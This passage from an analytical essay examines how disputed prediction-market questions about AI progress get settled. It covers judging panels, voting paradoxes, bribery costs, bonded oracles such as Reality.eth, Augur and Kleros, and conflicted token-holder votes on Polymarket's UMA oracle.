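Condorcet's theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which a question with a vague term may not have. Suppose 60% of AI researchers would call a borderline system AGI and 40% would not. The majority of a panel of five researchers drawn at random would still vote No about 32% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the system and about opinion in the field would have to give No a 32% chance. With 21 researchers, that chance falls to about 17%, so a larger panel makes the verdict more predictable even when there is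 no correct answer.

### How the order of voting can change the verdict

Many AI questions have several conditions that must all hold. Suppose that, under a contract, AI counts as being as good as professional forecasters only if it comes close enough to their accuracy, does so on a broad enough range of questions, and doesn't rely on human forecasts it can see. Three judges look at the same evidence and disagree as follows.

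| | Accurate enough | Broad enough | No reliance on human forecasts | All three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's verdict is Yes if it votes on each condition and combines the results, but a unanimous No if it votes on the whole question, even though no judge has made a logical error.

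The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always turn consistent individual views into a consistent group view if it treats all judges alike and all propositions alike.

The same conflict can arise under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, which use voting by condition. Suppose one judge takes the computer for a human and ranks it above two foils. A second judge also takes it for a human but ranks it last. The third identifies it as a machine but ranks it above two foils whom that judge also took for machines. The computer can then meet both conditions, although only the first judge both thought it human and ranked it above two foils.

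Neither method is always better. Suppose each judge is right about each condition 80% of the time, with independent errors. If all three conditions hold, three judges reach the correct Yes about 72% of the time when they vote on each condition separately, and about 52% when they vote on the whole question. If exactly one condition fails, they reach a false Yes about 8% of the time when they vote by condition, and about 4.5% when they vote on the whole question. In the notation for forecasting a verdict, voting on the whole question gives a lower f but a much higher m.

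The voting method affects forecasts before anyone has seen the evidence. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that all three conditions will hold and that exactly one will fail should forecast 40% if the panel will vote on each condition and 28% if it will vote on the question as a whole. The resolution criteria should specify the method, since a chair who already knows the judges' views could otherwise pick whichever method produces the verdict they want.

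Voting by condition shows where the judges disagreed, which partly makes up for a lack of written reasons. It also gives them a reason to vote insincerely. In the table, Judge A thinks the overall answer is No but can see that the method will produce a Yes. Judge A can change one vote, on breadth or on human forecasts, to get the No that all three judges think is correct.

### Who appoints the panel

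Whoever appoints the panel can effectively decide the verdict, without bribing anyone, by picking experts who have already taken a public position, such as that AGI is here or that it is decades away.

Kurzweil and Kapor dealt with this openly by giving each side a seat on the three-person panel. But if those two members vote for their own side, the third decides alone. The method also needs two identifiable sides, which a market with thousands of traders doesn't have. The exchange would probably appoint the whole panel, and its customers would again have to trust the exchange.

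People who know enough about frontier AI to judge it often work for an AI company, own shares in one, depend on one for research access or sell a competing product. Committees of financial firms that rule on whether a borrower has defaulted have a similar conflict of interest, since their members may trade the contracts affected by the ruling. The Turing test bet suggests a partial solution, because its committee needs technical knowledge to design a fair test but its judges only have to hold a conversation. Experts who write a protocol years ahead have less chance to favour a particular company's system than experts who rule after seeing the results.

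A panel isn't necessarily harder to bribe than one employee. Suppose five outside experts decide a $10 million contract, and each would lose $800,000 if caught. That covers the same reputation and legal costs as for the exchange employee in the earlier example, but no lost salary. The attacker needs three votes. If each bribe has a 10% chance of coming to light, and one discovery exposes everybody, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Each expert would then want about $217,000, so the three bribes would total $650,000, compared with $200,000 for the employee. But if two experts already favour Yes for honest reasons, the attacker needs only one more vote, which costs $80,000.

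Drawing the panel by lot from a larger pool shortly before the vote makes bribery harder. The 2019 council's founders suggested choosing at random who would vote on each verdict. If five judges are drawn from a pool of twenty people who would all otherwise vote No, an attacker who has to pay before the draw must bribe ten of them to get an even chance of controlling three seats. Random selection does less to keep a question's meaning stable, because the pool and its members' idea of what counts as impressive will both change over a decade. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules limit this change in meaning by defining a human as people understood the term in 2001, without machine or genetic enhancement, and by allowing changes to the general rules only if those rules prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

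Nearly all the obvious experts on the $10 million question about professional forecasters have a stake, because they run the contests and benchmarks or work with companies that sell forecasts. They would be useful as witnesses. Statisticians with no position in the market could judge the question, provided the criteria already specified the opponents, the questions and the margin.

Such a panel could also rule on whether AI would match superforecasters who work in teams and update their forecasts, a reading of the question that no contest has tested. This question is counterfactual, and the verdict depends on how sure the judges have to be. If the criteria required 95% confidence, as in the Othello example, the judges would rule No on the evidence from December 2026. If they only had to think it more likely than not, they might well split, and traders would be betting on which statisticians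 the exchange had picked.

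## Oracles with escalating stakes

Some blockchain projects have tried to resolve questions without letting an exchange pick the judges. They use an oracle, a procedure that reports outside facts to a market or contract so that it can pay out. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, which they lose if the answer is rejected. Anyone who disagrees can post a larger bond behind a different answer. If nobody does so within a set time, the last answer becomes the verdict. A dispute reaches the final stage, which is slow and expensive, only if both sides keep posting larger bonds.

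Designers expect this to happen rarely, because few people will put growing sums behind an answer that anyone can see is false. Reality.eth, Augur and Kleros all work on this principle but end in different ways. (Polymarket's oracle, UMA, goes from a fixed bond to a vote instead.)

### Reality.eth: double the bond or pay an arbitrator

Under the rules in Reality.eth's *White paper*, the person who asks a question chooses its wording, a waiting time and an arbitrator. Reality.eth's developers normally suggest 24 hours. Each new answer restarts the wait and needs a bond at least twice as large as the previous one. Until the wait ends, anyone can pay the arbitrator to make a final decision, which stops the bidding.

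A bond that starts at $100 and doubles with each new answer reaches $102,400 at the tenth doubling. If two sides take turns, the side that opened has by then posted $136,500 in total and the other side $68,200. This takes ten days if each answer arrives just before a one-day deadline.

People who gave a wrong answer lose their bonds to people who gave the right one. In the white paper's example, a question carries a reward of 100. Alice answers A with a bond of 1, Bob answers B with 2, Alice repeats A with 4 and Bob repeats B with 8. Charlie then backs A with 16, Dave backs B with 32, and Charlie backs A with 64. Nobody posts a higher bond, so A is the verdict. Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32. Charlie collects the reward, Dave's 32 and 8 of Bob's 10, but has to pay Alice 4 because she gave the same answer before him, which leaves him 136 ahead. Alice also gets Bob's other 2, so she ends up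 6 ahead. Charlie's payment to Alice rewards people who find the right answer early but can't afford the later bonds.

### When a challenge is worth making

A simplified game shows what the bonds do. Someone has posted b behind an answer. A challenger who posts 2b gets it back plus the b if the final stage agrees with the challenge, and loses the 2b if it doesn't. With a probability p of winning, the challenge pays on average when

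pb > (1 − p) × 2b

This simplifies to p > 2/3, so people who are only guessing should stay out.

But many challengers in a prediction market also hold contracts on the outcome. If winning the dispute is worth an extra S to a challenger, the threshold falls to

p > 2b ÷ (3b + S)

For a trader whose contracts would gain $1 million from a changed verdict, the thresholds are:

| Bond to beat | Chance of winning that makes a challenge worthwhile |
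|---|---|
| $100 | 0.02% |
| $10,000 | 1.9% |
| $100,000 | 15.4% |
| $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | 64.5% |

This trader should challenge a $10,000 bond even with a 2% chance of success. Bonds discourage a bad challenge only once they are about as large as the challenger's outside position.

In some cases, the real payouts are smaller than in the simplified game. If Charlie's first answer had ended the dispute between Alice and Bob, he would have risked 16 to win Bob's 8, and he would have had to pay 4 of that to Alice. Leaving aside the reward for the question, he would have needed to be 80% sure of winning to break even.

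### Augur: disputes that can split the token

Augur is a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain that opened in 2018. People who hold its token, REP, decide the outcomes. The creator of a market names someone to report first, and other holders can then dispute the report by staking REP on a different answer. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015), in *Augur*, set the size of each dispute bond:

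new bond = 2 × (all stake on the market) − 3 × (stake already on the new answer)

If the first report puts 100 REP on Yes and two sides keep overturning each other, the stakes grow like this:

| Step | New stake | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report: Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Dispute: No | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Dispute: Yes | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Dispute: No | 600 | 400 | 800 |
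| Dispute: Yes | 1,200 | 1,600 | 800 |

After every successful dispute, the leading answer has exactly twice as much stake as the other. Under the earlier rules, the winners received all of the losers' stake, a return of 50%. In the second version of the paper, *Augur* (2015), the system destroys a fifth of the forfeited tokens, which cuts the return to 40%. Someone with no other money riding on the outcome therefore has to be about 71% sure before disputing, up from 67%.

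Many people can pool their tokens to fill a bond. While bonds are below 0.02% of all REP, the next dispute round starts immediately. Above that, it waits for a new weekly window to give people time to raise money. When someone fills a bond of at least 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens, the token splits. Reaching a split takes at most 20 rounds, even from the smallest first report.

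In a split, which Augur calls a fork, the system creates a separate version of REP for each possible answer, including Invalid. Holders have up to 60 days to move each token into one version and can't move it again. The version that receives the most tokens determines the verdict. Tokens that nobody moves become useless. All of Augur's other unsettled markets have to wait.

The designers expect traders to avoid any version whose holders lied about the outcome. Its tokens would then earn no fees and lose their value, even if that version had won. An attacker could control the verdict but would destroy the tokens used to do it. Peterson and colleagues call the system secure if

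money an attacker could capture < tokens needed to win × loss in value per token

*Augur* assumes that about half of all REP tokens move to the true version and that false tokens are worth nothing. It also allows for bets on other sites that copy Augur's verdicts, worth up to half the money in Augur's own markets. An attacker who sacrificed half of all REP could then capture 1.5 times the money in those markets, so REP's total value must be at least three times that money. The earlier paper assumed that only a fifth of tokens would move, which requires 7.5 times. Augur adjusts its fees with a target of five times. But nobody can measure the bets on other sites, so the designers concede that they can never be certain an attack would be unprofitable.

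### Kleros: a larger jury after each appeal

Kleros is a service for resolving disputes. People stake a token called PNK for a chance to serve as jurors, and staking more tokens raises that chance. As Wolters Kluwer's *What can mediators learn from Kleros* explains, the majority decides the case, and jurors who voted with it share the fee and the tokens lost by those who didn't. *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum* counts more than 1,500 disputes since the service started in 2019.

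Kleros lets anyone appeal, and usually asks both sides to pay towards the next round. According to Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0*, the size of the jury grows by the rule

next jury = 2 × current jury + 1

A jury of three grows to 7, 15, 31 and then 63, so each new jury has more seats than all the earlier ones combined.

Larger juries make it less likely that an attacker with a minority of the staked tokens will gain control by luck. Someone with 20% of the tokens has a 10.4% chance of controlling a majority of three seats, 3.3% of seven and 0.4% of fifteen. But an attacker with 60% of the tokens benefits from larger juries, with chances that rise from 65% to 71% and then 79%. Appeals to larger juries therefore make it more likely that whoever has most of the stake will win.

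*The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* describes how someone who asks a question on Reality.eth (formerly Realitio) can name Kleros as the arbitrator. A dispute can then go through a series of bonds, a jury and several appeals. Reality.eth's developers acknowledge that bonds do not produce true information by themselves, because a person who posts one is betting on what the arbitrator would decide. The bonds only reduce how often anyone has to ask the arbitrator for a ruling.

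### Why voters are supposed to tell the truth

Whether the last stage is a jury or a split, people choose an answer and nobody outside the system checks whether they are right. Designers rely on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can coordinate without talking if one choice stands out. When asked where they would meet a stranger in New York with no agreed place, many people chose Grand Central Station. In a vote, the focal answer is the one each voter expects the others to give, and so gives too.

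Suppose voters earn a reward P for being in the majority and nothing otherwise. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* sets out what one voter earns:

| | Votes No | Votes Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | P | 0 |
| Most others vote Yes | 0 | P |

If the answer is plainly No, every voter can see this and knows that the others can too. They could earn the same reward by all voting Yes, but they would have to coordinate. Jurors on Kleros can talk to each other, since nobody can stop anonymous people from communicating. Kleros relies on appeals to limit the damage from collusion, because jurors in an early round do best by predicting what later jurors will decide, and they don't know who those jurors will be.

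This works much less well for a vague term. Suppose a voter has studied the evidence on AI forecasting and thinks the answer is No, because the ten-bot team scored slightly below the professionals. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that most voters will be impressed by AI's win in the Metaculus Cup and choose Yes. Voting Yes earns her 0.6P on average and voting No earns 0.4P, so she votes Yes. Her own opinion matters only as evidence of what other people think. It is very good evidence when the question is about a score, because everyone can look up the same number, but weak evidence when the question is about what "as good as" means, so she'll look for public clues such as headlines, comments or the market price.

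The market price is a particularly bad clue for voters to use. If Yes trades at 80 cents, a voter has reason to expect a Yes majority, but the traders who pay 80 cents may only be guessing how the voters will vote. Each group can then justify its choice by pointing to the other, and nobody has to consider what the question means.

Critics worry that the focal answer will be whichever reading the least sophisticated voters find easiest. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* gives the company's reply that rewards and appeals make lazy voting less likely. They probably do, but a juror who works hard and concludes that the popular reading is wrong still loses money by voting against it.

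Participants in a discussion of *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* compared such votes to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces that others will pick. The proposal's author replied that Keynes was describing the stock market, where prices are still useful. People will also stop using a court that gives unjust rulings, which would lower the value of the jurors' tokens. This incentive should discourage rulings that nearly everyone considers outrageous, but it has little effect when customers disagree about which ruling would be unjust.

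### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In January 2015 the researcher Andrew Miller found a way to exploit the rewards for voting with the majority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose the true answer is No and an attacker wants Yes. The attacker promises to pay anyone who votes Yes slightly more than the normal reward, P + ε, but only if Yes loses. One voter's earnings are now:

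| | Votes No | Votes Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | P | P + ε |
| Most others vote Yes | 0 | P |

Voting Yes pays more whatever the others do. If everyone works this out, Yes wins and the attacker owes nothing.

The attacker does need enough money to make the promise believable. Suppose each of 1,001 voters earns $10 for being in the majority and loses $50 for being in the minority. A bribe of $61 makes voting Yes the better choice whether Yes wins or loses. At most 500 people can vote Yes and still lose, so the attacker has to lock up $30,500 in a contract that pays automatically. If only 400 people believe the offer, the attack fails and the attacker pays them $24,400, which is a small risk for a $10 million question.

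Traders on the other side can offer a counter-bribe, promising to pay No voters if No loses. Each voter would then do best by voting against the expected majority, because the bribes go only to voters on the losing side. The vote would probably split nearly evenly, and the losing briber would owe money to almost half the voters. This makes the attack expensive, but the verdict now depends on two bribes. Someone also has to fund the counter-bribe, and a trader with $1,000 in No contracts will hope that a richer trader does it.

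Secret ballots can stop people from copying each other's votes. Voters first publish a scrambled version of their vote, called a hash, and reveal the vote itself after everyone has committed. Otherwise, everyone would wait until the last moment to see how others vote. *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (Ethereum Foundation, 2015) argues that secrecy still leaves room for credible collusion on Augur. A voter can show an attacker their vote before the reveal, or the attacker can wait until the votes are public and have the bribe contract pay on that basis.

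Appeals force the attacker to offer bribes to more jurors. One Kleros supporter argued in *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* that jurors don't know who will serve in the next round, and that later jurors can read the reasons given by earlier ones. After seven appeals, a jury of three grows to 511. But at the rewards and penalties above, the attacker would need to lock up only $15,555 to cover the bribes for that last jury. The bribe has to match what jurors stand to lose, which can be tiny compared with the money at stake in the market they are deciding.

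Splitting the token is a better defence because it can make the attacker pay even if the bribe works. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) argued that a large enough attacker can exploit any system that relies only on its own participants. According to a summary on Early Days of Ethereum, the software cannot distinguish an honest 80% from 80% made up of attackers. Buterin proposed creating a currency for each answer and letting users choose between them. A voter who moves $1,000 of tokens to the false version loses $1,000 if users abandon it, whether or not that version won the vote. The attacker has to compensate voters for that loss, so the bribe is no longer free. This defence depends on users agreeing about which version is false.

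### Rich traders and slow disputes

A rich trader can try to make a dispute too expensive for anyone else to continue. Reality.eth requires each bond to be at least double the last, so someone could raise it from $100 to $1 million, leaving opponents 24 hours to find $2 million. Opponents can instead pay the arbitrator's fee for a ruling, which is cheaper. The cost of stopping a rich liar is therefore that fee, and the verdict depends on how hard the arbitrator is to corrupt.

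Augur instead gives people time to pool their tokens. If the leading answer is plainly false, outsiders should be happy to contribute, because they can earn a nearly certain 40% return by helping to overturn it.

A person can also delay a settlement on purpose. On Reality.eth, they can use two accounts to post both answers and keep restarting the clock. The bonds one account loses go to the other, so they mainly have to tie up money and risk a stranger joining in. Augur makes this more expensive by destroying a fifth of the losing stake, but a split there holds up every other market for up to 60 days.

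Forcing a split might not cost much. In October 2025, Omelchenko put the price at about 200,000 REP in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*. That would be about $118,000 at the 59 cents per token shown by CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* in early December 2026, or about $32,000 at October's low of 16 cents. Delaying a $10 million payout by 60 days would cost the winners roughly $82,000 in interest at 5% a year. At October's price, forcing a split would have cost less than that, so a losing trader could have threatened to do it unless the winners handed over part of their money.

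Some bonded disputes have a strict time limit. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, lets people challenge claims about its own records. A computer can recalculate those records from the same inputs, so there is always exactly one correct answer. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, disputes therefore end within a fixed period, even if attackers try to delay them. This method can't settle a dispute over what "as good as" was supposed to mean in a forecasting question, because a computer can't calculate the answer.

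### What happens when few people vote

The estimate that an attacker needs half of all REP assumes that nearly everyone takes part in a split. Holders who aren't sure of the answer may stay away, because moving a token to the wrong version can make it worthless. *Cryptoeconomic oracles* points out that an attacker could then win with less than 51% of the tokens. According to the paper, the problem is likely to be worse for Kleros than for Augur, since reasonable jurors often disagree about the cases Kleros handles. Augur tries to discourage abstention by making unmoved tokens useless, but this doesn't influence holders who have stopped paying attention.

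In 2025 Micah Zoltu, who works on Augur, raised 200,000 REP to force its first split, knowing that the contributors would lose their tokens. According to Omelchenko, Zoltu wanted to reduce the REP holders to "people who are actually paying attention", and chose a time when Augur had no active markets to disrupt. Zoltu expected the disputes to take 12 to 20 weeks and the split another two months. At that speed, a contract due on 31 December 2026 might not pay out until July 2027.

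Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* dated the split to about 4 June 2026. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* reported that a market about NASA's Artemis II mission to the Moon caused it. That market is a good test of whether holders take part and whether the software works, but it is a much easier test than a vague question would be, because people can look up what happened.

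Augur's developers have since proposed a new design that would create and auction replacement tokens after a split, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. They estimate that an attack would cost 134% of the token's total value, up from about 92%, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*.

CoinMarketCap put that total value at about $6.5 million in December 2026. The figure is only a rough guide, because the price had tripled in a day with no recorded trading, and the listing still carried a notice for holders of the old token to migrate. But it is still far below the $30 million that *Augur* would require for a $10 million market, or the $50 million target in its rules. Half of all REP would cost about $3.2 million at that price, although buying that much would raise the price. Even if an attack cost 134% of the token's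 total value, or $8.7 million, it could earn more than that.

### When only the meaning is in dispute

Suppose the $10 million contract on whether AI is as good as professional forecasters uses one of these oracles. Everyone accepts the contest results. Someone posts Yes with a $100 bond, citing AI's win in the Metaculus Cup. Someone else posts No with a $200 bond, citing the ten-bot team's narrow loss to the professionals.

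If both sides think the last stage is equally likely to choose either reading, and each has $2 million to gain, neither has a reason to stop early. The formula's threshold stays below 50% until the bond to beat reaches $2 million, which takes more than 14 doublings. By then they have spent about two weeks raising their stakes without learning anything about AI. Outsiders won't help much, because on Augur they need to be 71% sure of the verdict before a dispute is worth funding, and nobody can be that sure when either verdict is equally likely. The people who keep bidding will mostly be those with the largest positions.

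Disagreement among honest voters also makes the last stage cheaper to corrupt. Suppose holders move 22% of all REP to No and 18% to Yes, and leave the rest where it is. An attacker who wants Yes then needs only slightly more than 4% of all REP, worth about $260,000 at December's price. If traders find both readings reasonable, both versions of the token may keep some value. If each Yes token keeps half its value, the attack costs about $130,000. If the answer were a plain fact, the attacker would have to outvote everyone who took part and would probably lose every token used.

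Augur's designers foresaw this possibility. Their example is a 2006 contract on the exchange TradeSports about whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace. North Korea did so, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. TradeSports followed the text and ruled that the conditions had not been met. On Augur, the designers wrote, token holders might have split between following the contract's text and following its purpose, and more than one version of REP might have kept its value. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* mentions a similar disagreement over an Augur market on control of the US House of Representatives after the midterm elections. That disagreement ended before it could force a split.

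The same proposal is designed to avoid splitting a community over a case that doesn't justify a split. Voters who disagree with the verdict state how much support a breakaway version would need before they would join it. Suppose three groups disagree. The first holds 15% of the tokens and requires at least 10% support, the second holds 10% and requires 20%, and the third holds 5% and requires 40%. Together they hold 30%, which is less than the third group requires, so it stays. The other two hold 25% between them, which is enough for both, so they leave.

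But the traders' money can't be in both versions. Under this proposal, the main version settles all existing contracts, and on Augur, the version with the most tokens determines the payout. A trader whose interpretation of the question loses might keep valuable tokens but still loses the bet.

Under Augur's rules, reporters should choose Invalid for a market that is ambiguous or subjective, and every contract then pays 50 cents. But this gives voters a third answer to coordinate on, and they still have to judge whether the wording was ambiguous enough. Reality.eth expects similar trouble with badly phrased questions and suggests that arbitrators publish policies for handling them. A published policy would be more useful for the $10 million contract than a bond of any size, because traders would know from the start whose interpretation counted, whereas Augur's voters are whoever holds the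 tokens when a dispute arises.

This kind of oracle would handle a narrower contract well. If the question were only about the ten-bot team's score, anyone could challenge a false Yes, confident that an honest arbitrator or jury would agree. The dispute would probably end at the first challenge, for a few hundred dollars.

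## Token-holder votes on Polymarket: how disputes have gone

Polymarket's oracle, UMA, requires the same bond for each challenge. After a second challenge, holders of the UMA token vote on the outcome. There were 354 such votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). These votes provide plenty of evidence on how token holders handle arguments about what a question means.

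### From proposal to vote

Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 under Polymarket's rules. Anyone can then challenge the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out. A first challenge restarts the process with a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote.

The restart helps when somebody has proposed an answer too early. *The Resolution Process*, part of the independent PolymarketGuide, explains that people often wait for something to change before making the second proposal. If nobody challenges the second proposal, the market pays out on it. UMA holders still vote on the first, but that vote then decides only who loses a bond.

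According to UMA's *FAQs*, a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond. At the usual bond, a challenger risks $750 to win $375. A trader who would also gain $10,000 from a changed verdict can expect to profit on average from a challenge with even a 7% chance of success. At the same bond, a losing trader can force a vote on a $100 million market by risking $1,500.

Before the vote, people argue over the evidence for a day or two on Discord. UMA holders then have 24 hours to submit a secret vote and another 24 to reveal it. Each staked token counts as one vote, and "too early" is one of the possible answers. Anyone who backs a losing answer or fails to vote loses 0.1% of their stake, which goes to the voters who backed the winner. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

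UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to take part and at least 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. Staked tokens that aren't voted count towards the total, so the winning answer needs more than 65% of the votes cast. At 2025's average turnout of 92%, it would have needed about 71%, and at that year's lowest turnout of 67%, it would have needed 97%.

The second threshold used to be 50%. UMA's proposal to raise it, *Increase SPAT to 65%*, argued that a verdict shouldn't stand when nearly half the voters disagreed, and found that the change would have affected only 6 of 291 votes in 2025. A vote that misses either threshold goes to another round. After four or five failed rounds (UMA's documents give both figures), voters can delete the question without answering it.

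UMA reports that over one year, 14 votes failed in their first round, with the leading answer averaging 45% of the vote. In the second round, 13 of them passed, and the average rose to 77%. UMA takes this as evidence that voters converge on a stronger consensus. More discussion may have persuaded them, but secrecy stops voters from copying each other only in the first round. By the second, they had seen the first round's result, and the penalty gave them a reason to join whichever side was ahead.

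### The price of a false verdict

UMA says an attacker would need 65% of all its tokens to corrupt a vote. Under its rules the attacker would need fewer, because only staked tokens count. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens in July 2025, roughly 30% of the tokens in an average vote. That implies about 22 million tokens in an average vote and, at 92% turnout, about 24 million staked.

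Devor gives a price of 51 cents per token in May 2026 and a total value of roughly $46 million, which implies about 90 million tokens altogether. If the stake was still the same size, these were the costs:

| What an attacker buys | Tokens | Cost at 51 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of all tokens | 58.6 million | $30 million |
| Unstaked tokens, until they make up 65% of the enlarged stake | 43.7 million | $22 million |
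| 65% of the tokens already staked | 15.3 million | $7.8 million |
| Just over 35% of the tokens already staked, enough to block any verdict | 8.2 million | $4.2 million |

Buying this many tokens would push the price up, but the attacker could sell them afterwards, so the real cost is the value they lose. UMA locks staked tokens for a week, giving the price time to fall before an attacker can sell. If the price halved, the attack in the third row would cost about $3.9 million. On Augur, a false verdict that splits the token can leave the attacker with worthless tokens, whereas an attacker who wins a UMA vote keeps every token and also collects the honest voters' penalties.

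Trading in Polymarket's biggest disputed contracts far exceeded these sums, reaching $242 million in one and $144 million in another. Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. But if only a tenth of the $144 million was still at stake when the vote began, an attacker could have earned more from a false verdict than the $7.8 million it would have cost.

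An earlier version of UMA's documentation set a stricter standard. It said that 51% of all tokens must cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the oracle, and that UMA could maintain this by charging contracts fees and buying tokens. At May's price, 51% of all tokens cost about $23 million, so a single contract with more than that at stake would violate the standard.

In June 2026, nine of the largest token holders controlled half the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Together they could block any verdict without buying any more tokens, but they would need another 15% of the stake to decide a vote.

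### How common disputes are

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) downloaded Polymarket's full list of events on 27 October 2025 and found that 558 of the 140,582 events, or 0.4%, had been challenged. (They also found that language models could reproduce most UMA verdicts.) Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the 12 months to May 2026. One reason this figure is lower is that a vote requires two challenges.

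Both rates understate the importance of disputes. The 140,582 events included markets that were still open, some of which may have been disputed later. More importantly, counting events gives a tiny market the same weight as a huge one. The disputed events had drawn $972 million in trading, an average of $1.7 million each.

The number of disputes has also grown. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets went to arbitration from January to mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

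### Voters who have bet on the outcome

Polymarket's website calls UMA holders "an impartial arbiter". In May 2026 two newspapers checked this by comparing voters' accounts with traders' accounts in public blockchain records.

Chepkova reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest accounts held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

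Barron's randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that UMA holders had decided over a four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and all of these voters chose the answer that would pay them.

The newspapers' rates of about 20% and 72% are too far apart for chance to explain, since 36 hits in a sample of 50 suggests a true rate between 58% and 83%. The newspapers probably covered different disputes or used different rules for linking accounts. Both rates could be too low, because a voter can bet from a separate account that nobody can trace.

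These studies show that many voters have a conflict of interest, but they don't show that money changed anyone's vote. Someone who honestly thinks the answer is Yes has good reason to buy Yes and then vote Yes, so one would expect perfect agreement between bets and votes from honest and dishonest bettors alike. Comparing bettors with other voters in the same dispute would be more revealing, as would looking for people who changed their vote after selling one side and buying the other.

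Some voters defend voting on questions they have bet on. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to doing so regularly and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake are more likely to have read the rules, but they could post their evidence on Discord and leave the voting to others.

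UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes were "meaningless to the final resolution". That may be correct if one subtracts those votes from the total, but voters also influence each other. In March 2026, UMA holders were about to decide whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping that month. A voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the price of Yes climbed as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Other voters could read the announcement, and they stood to lose tokens if they ended up in the minority. A large voter could also profit from such a jump without winning the vote, by buying before the announcement and selling after it. Barron's doesn't report that this voter did so.

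Polymarket replied that penalties give voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But at May's price, a voter with 10% of the tokens in an average vote held about $1.1 million worth and would lose only about $1,100 for a wrong vote. A modest bet could be worth more than that. UMA itself describes the penalties as small and relies mainly on voters' fear that a corrupt verdict would destroy the token's value. As on Kleros, this fear does little to restrain voters when customers disagree about which verdict is right.

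Polymarket also argued that the system makes the whole market accountable and avoids relying on a central decision maker. Outsiders can inspect the votes, as both newspapers did for their research, but they couldn't do the same with an exchange's internal committee.

### Three disputes about meaning

The smallest of the three was the 2025 contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, which resolved Yes before any qualifying agreement existed. Polymarket had clarified that it was too early to resolve the contract Yes. UMA holders voted Yes anyway, and a large holder cast a substantial number of the votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket admitted that the verdict contradicted its clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure".

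This verdict is hard to defend, since even the platform that wrote the question rejected it, though people can argue about when talks become an agreement. The 50% threshold still applied, so a large holder needed less support from others than under the current rules. Polymarket's refusal to pay was also inconsistent, because in another case it refunded traders after saying that UMA "got this resolution wrong".

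The second dispute was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and the end of June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The market drew $242 million in trading. The first proposed verdict was Yes, but after nine days and several challenges the market resolved No.

A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that "most people would not think of that as a suit". The question didn't specify whether to use the technical definition or ordinary usage. The Defiant notes that UMA holders had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. That ruling is a good argument for No, because a trader who had looked it up could have predicted the later verdict. Losing traders accused large UMA holders of manipulation, which Lambur denied, and The Defiant found no proof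 of it.

More than 57% of the trading, about $138 million, took place in the last six days, when the market should already have been settled. The traders could all see the same photographs and were mostly betting on how the token holders would vote.

In June 2026, traders disagreed about whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by the 15th. The two governments had announced a memorandum of understanding, and Trump had called the deal "complete". Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reported more than $345 million in total trading on whether and when the two countries would make peace.

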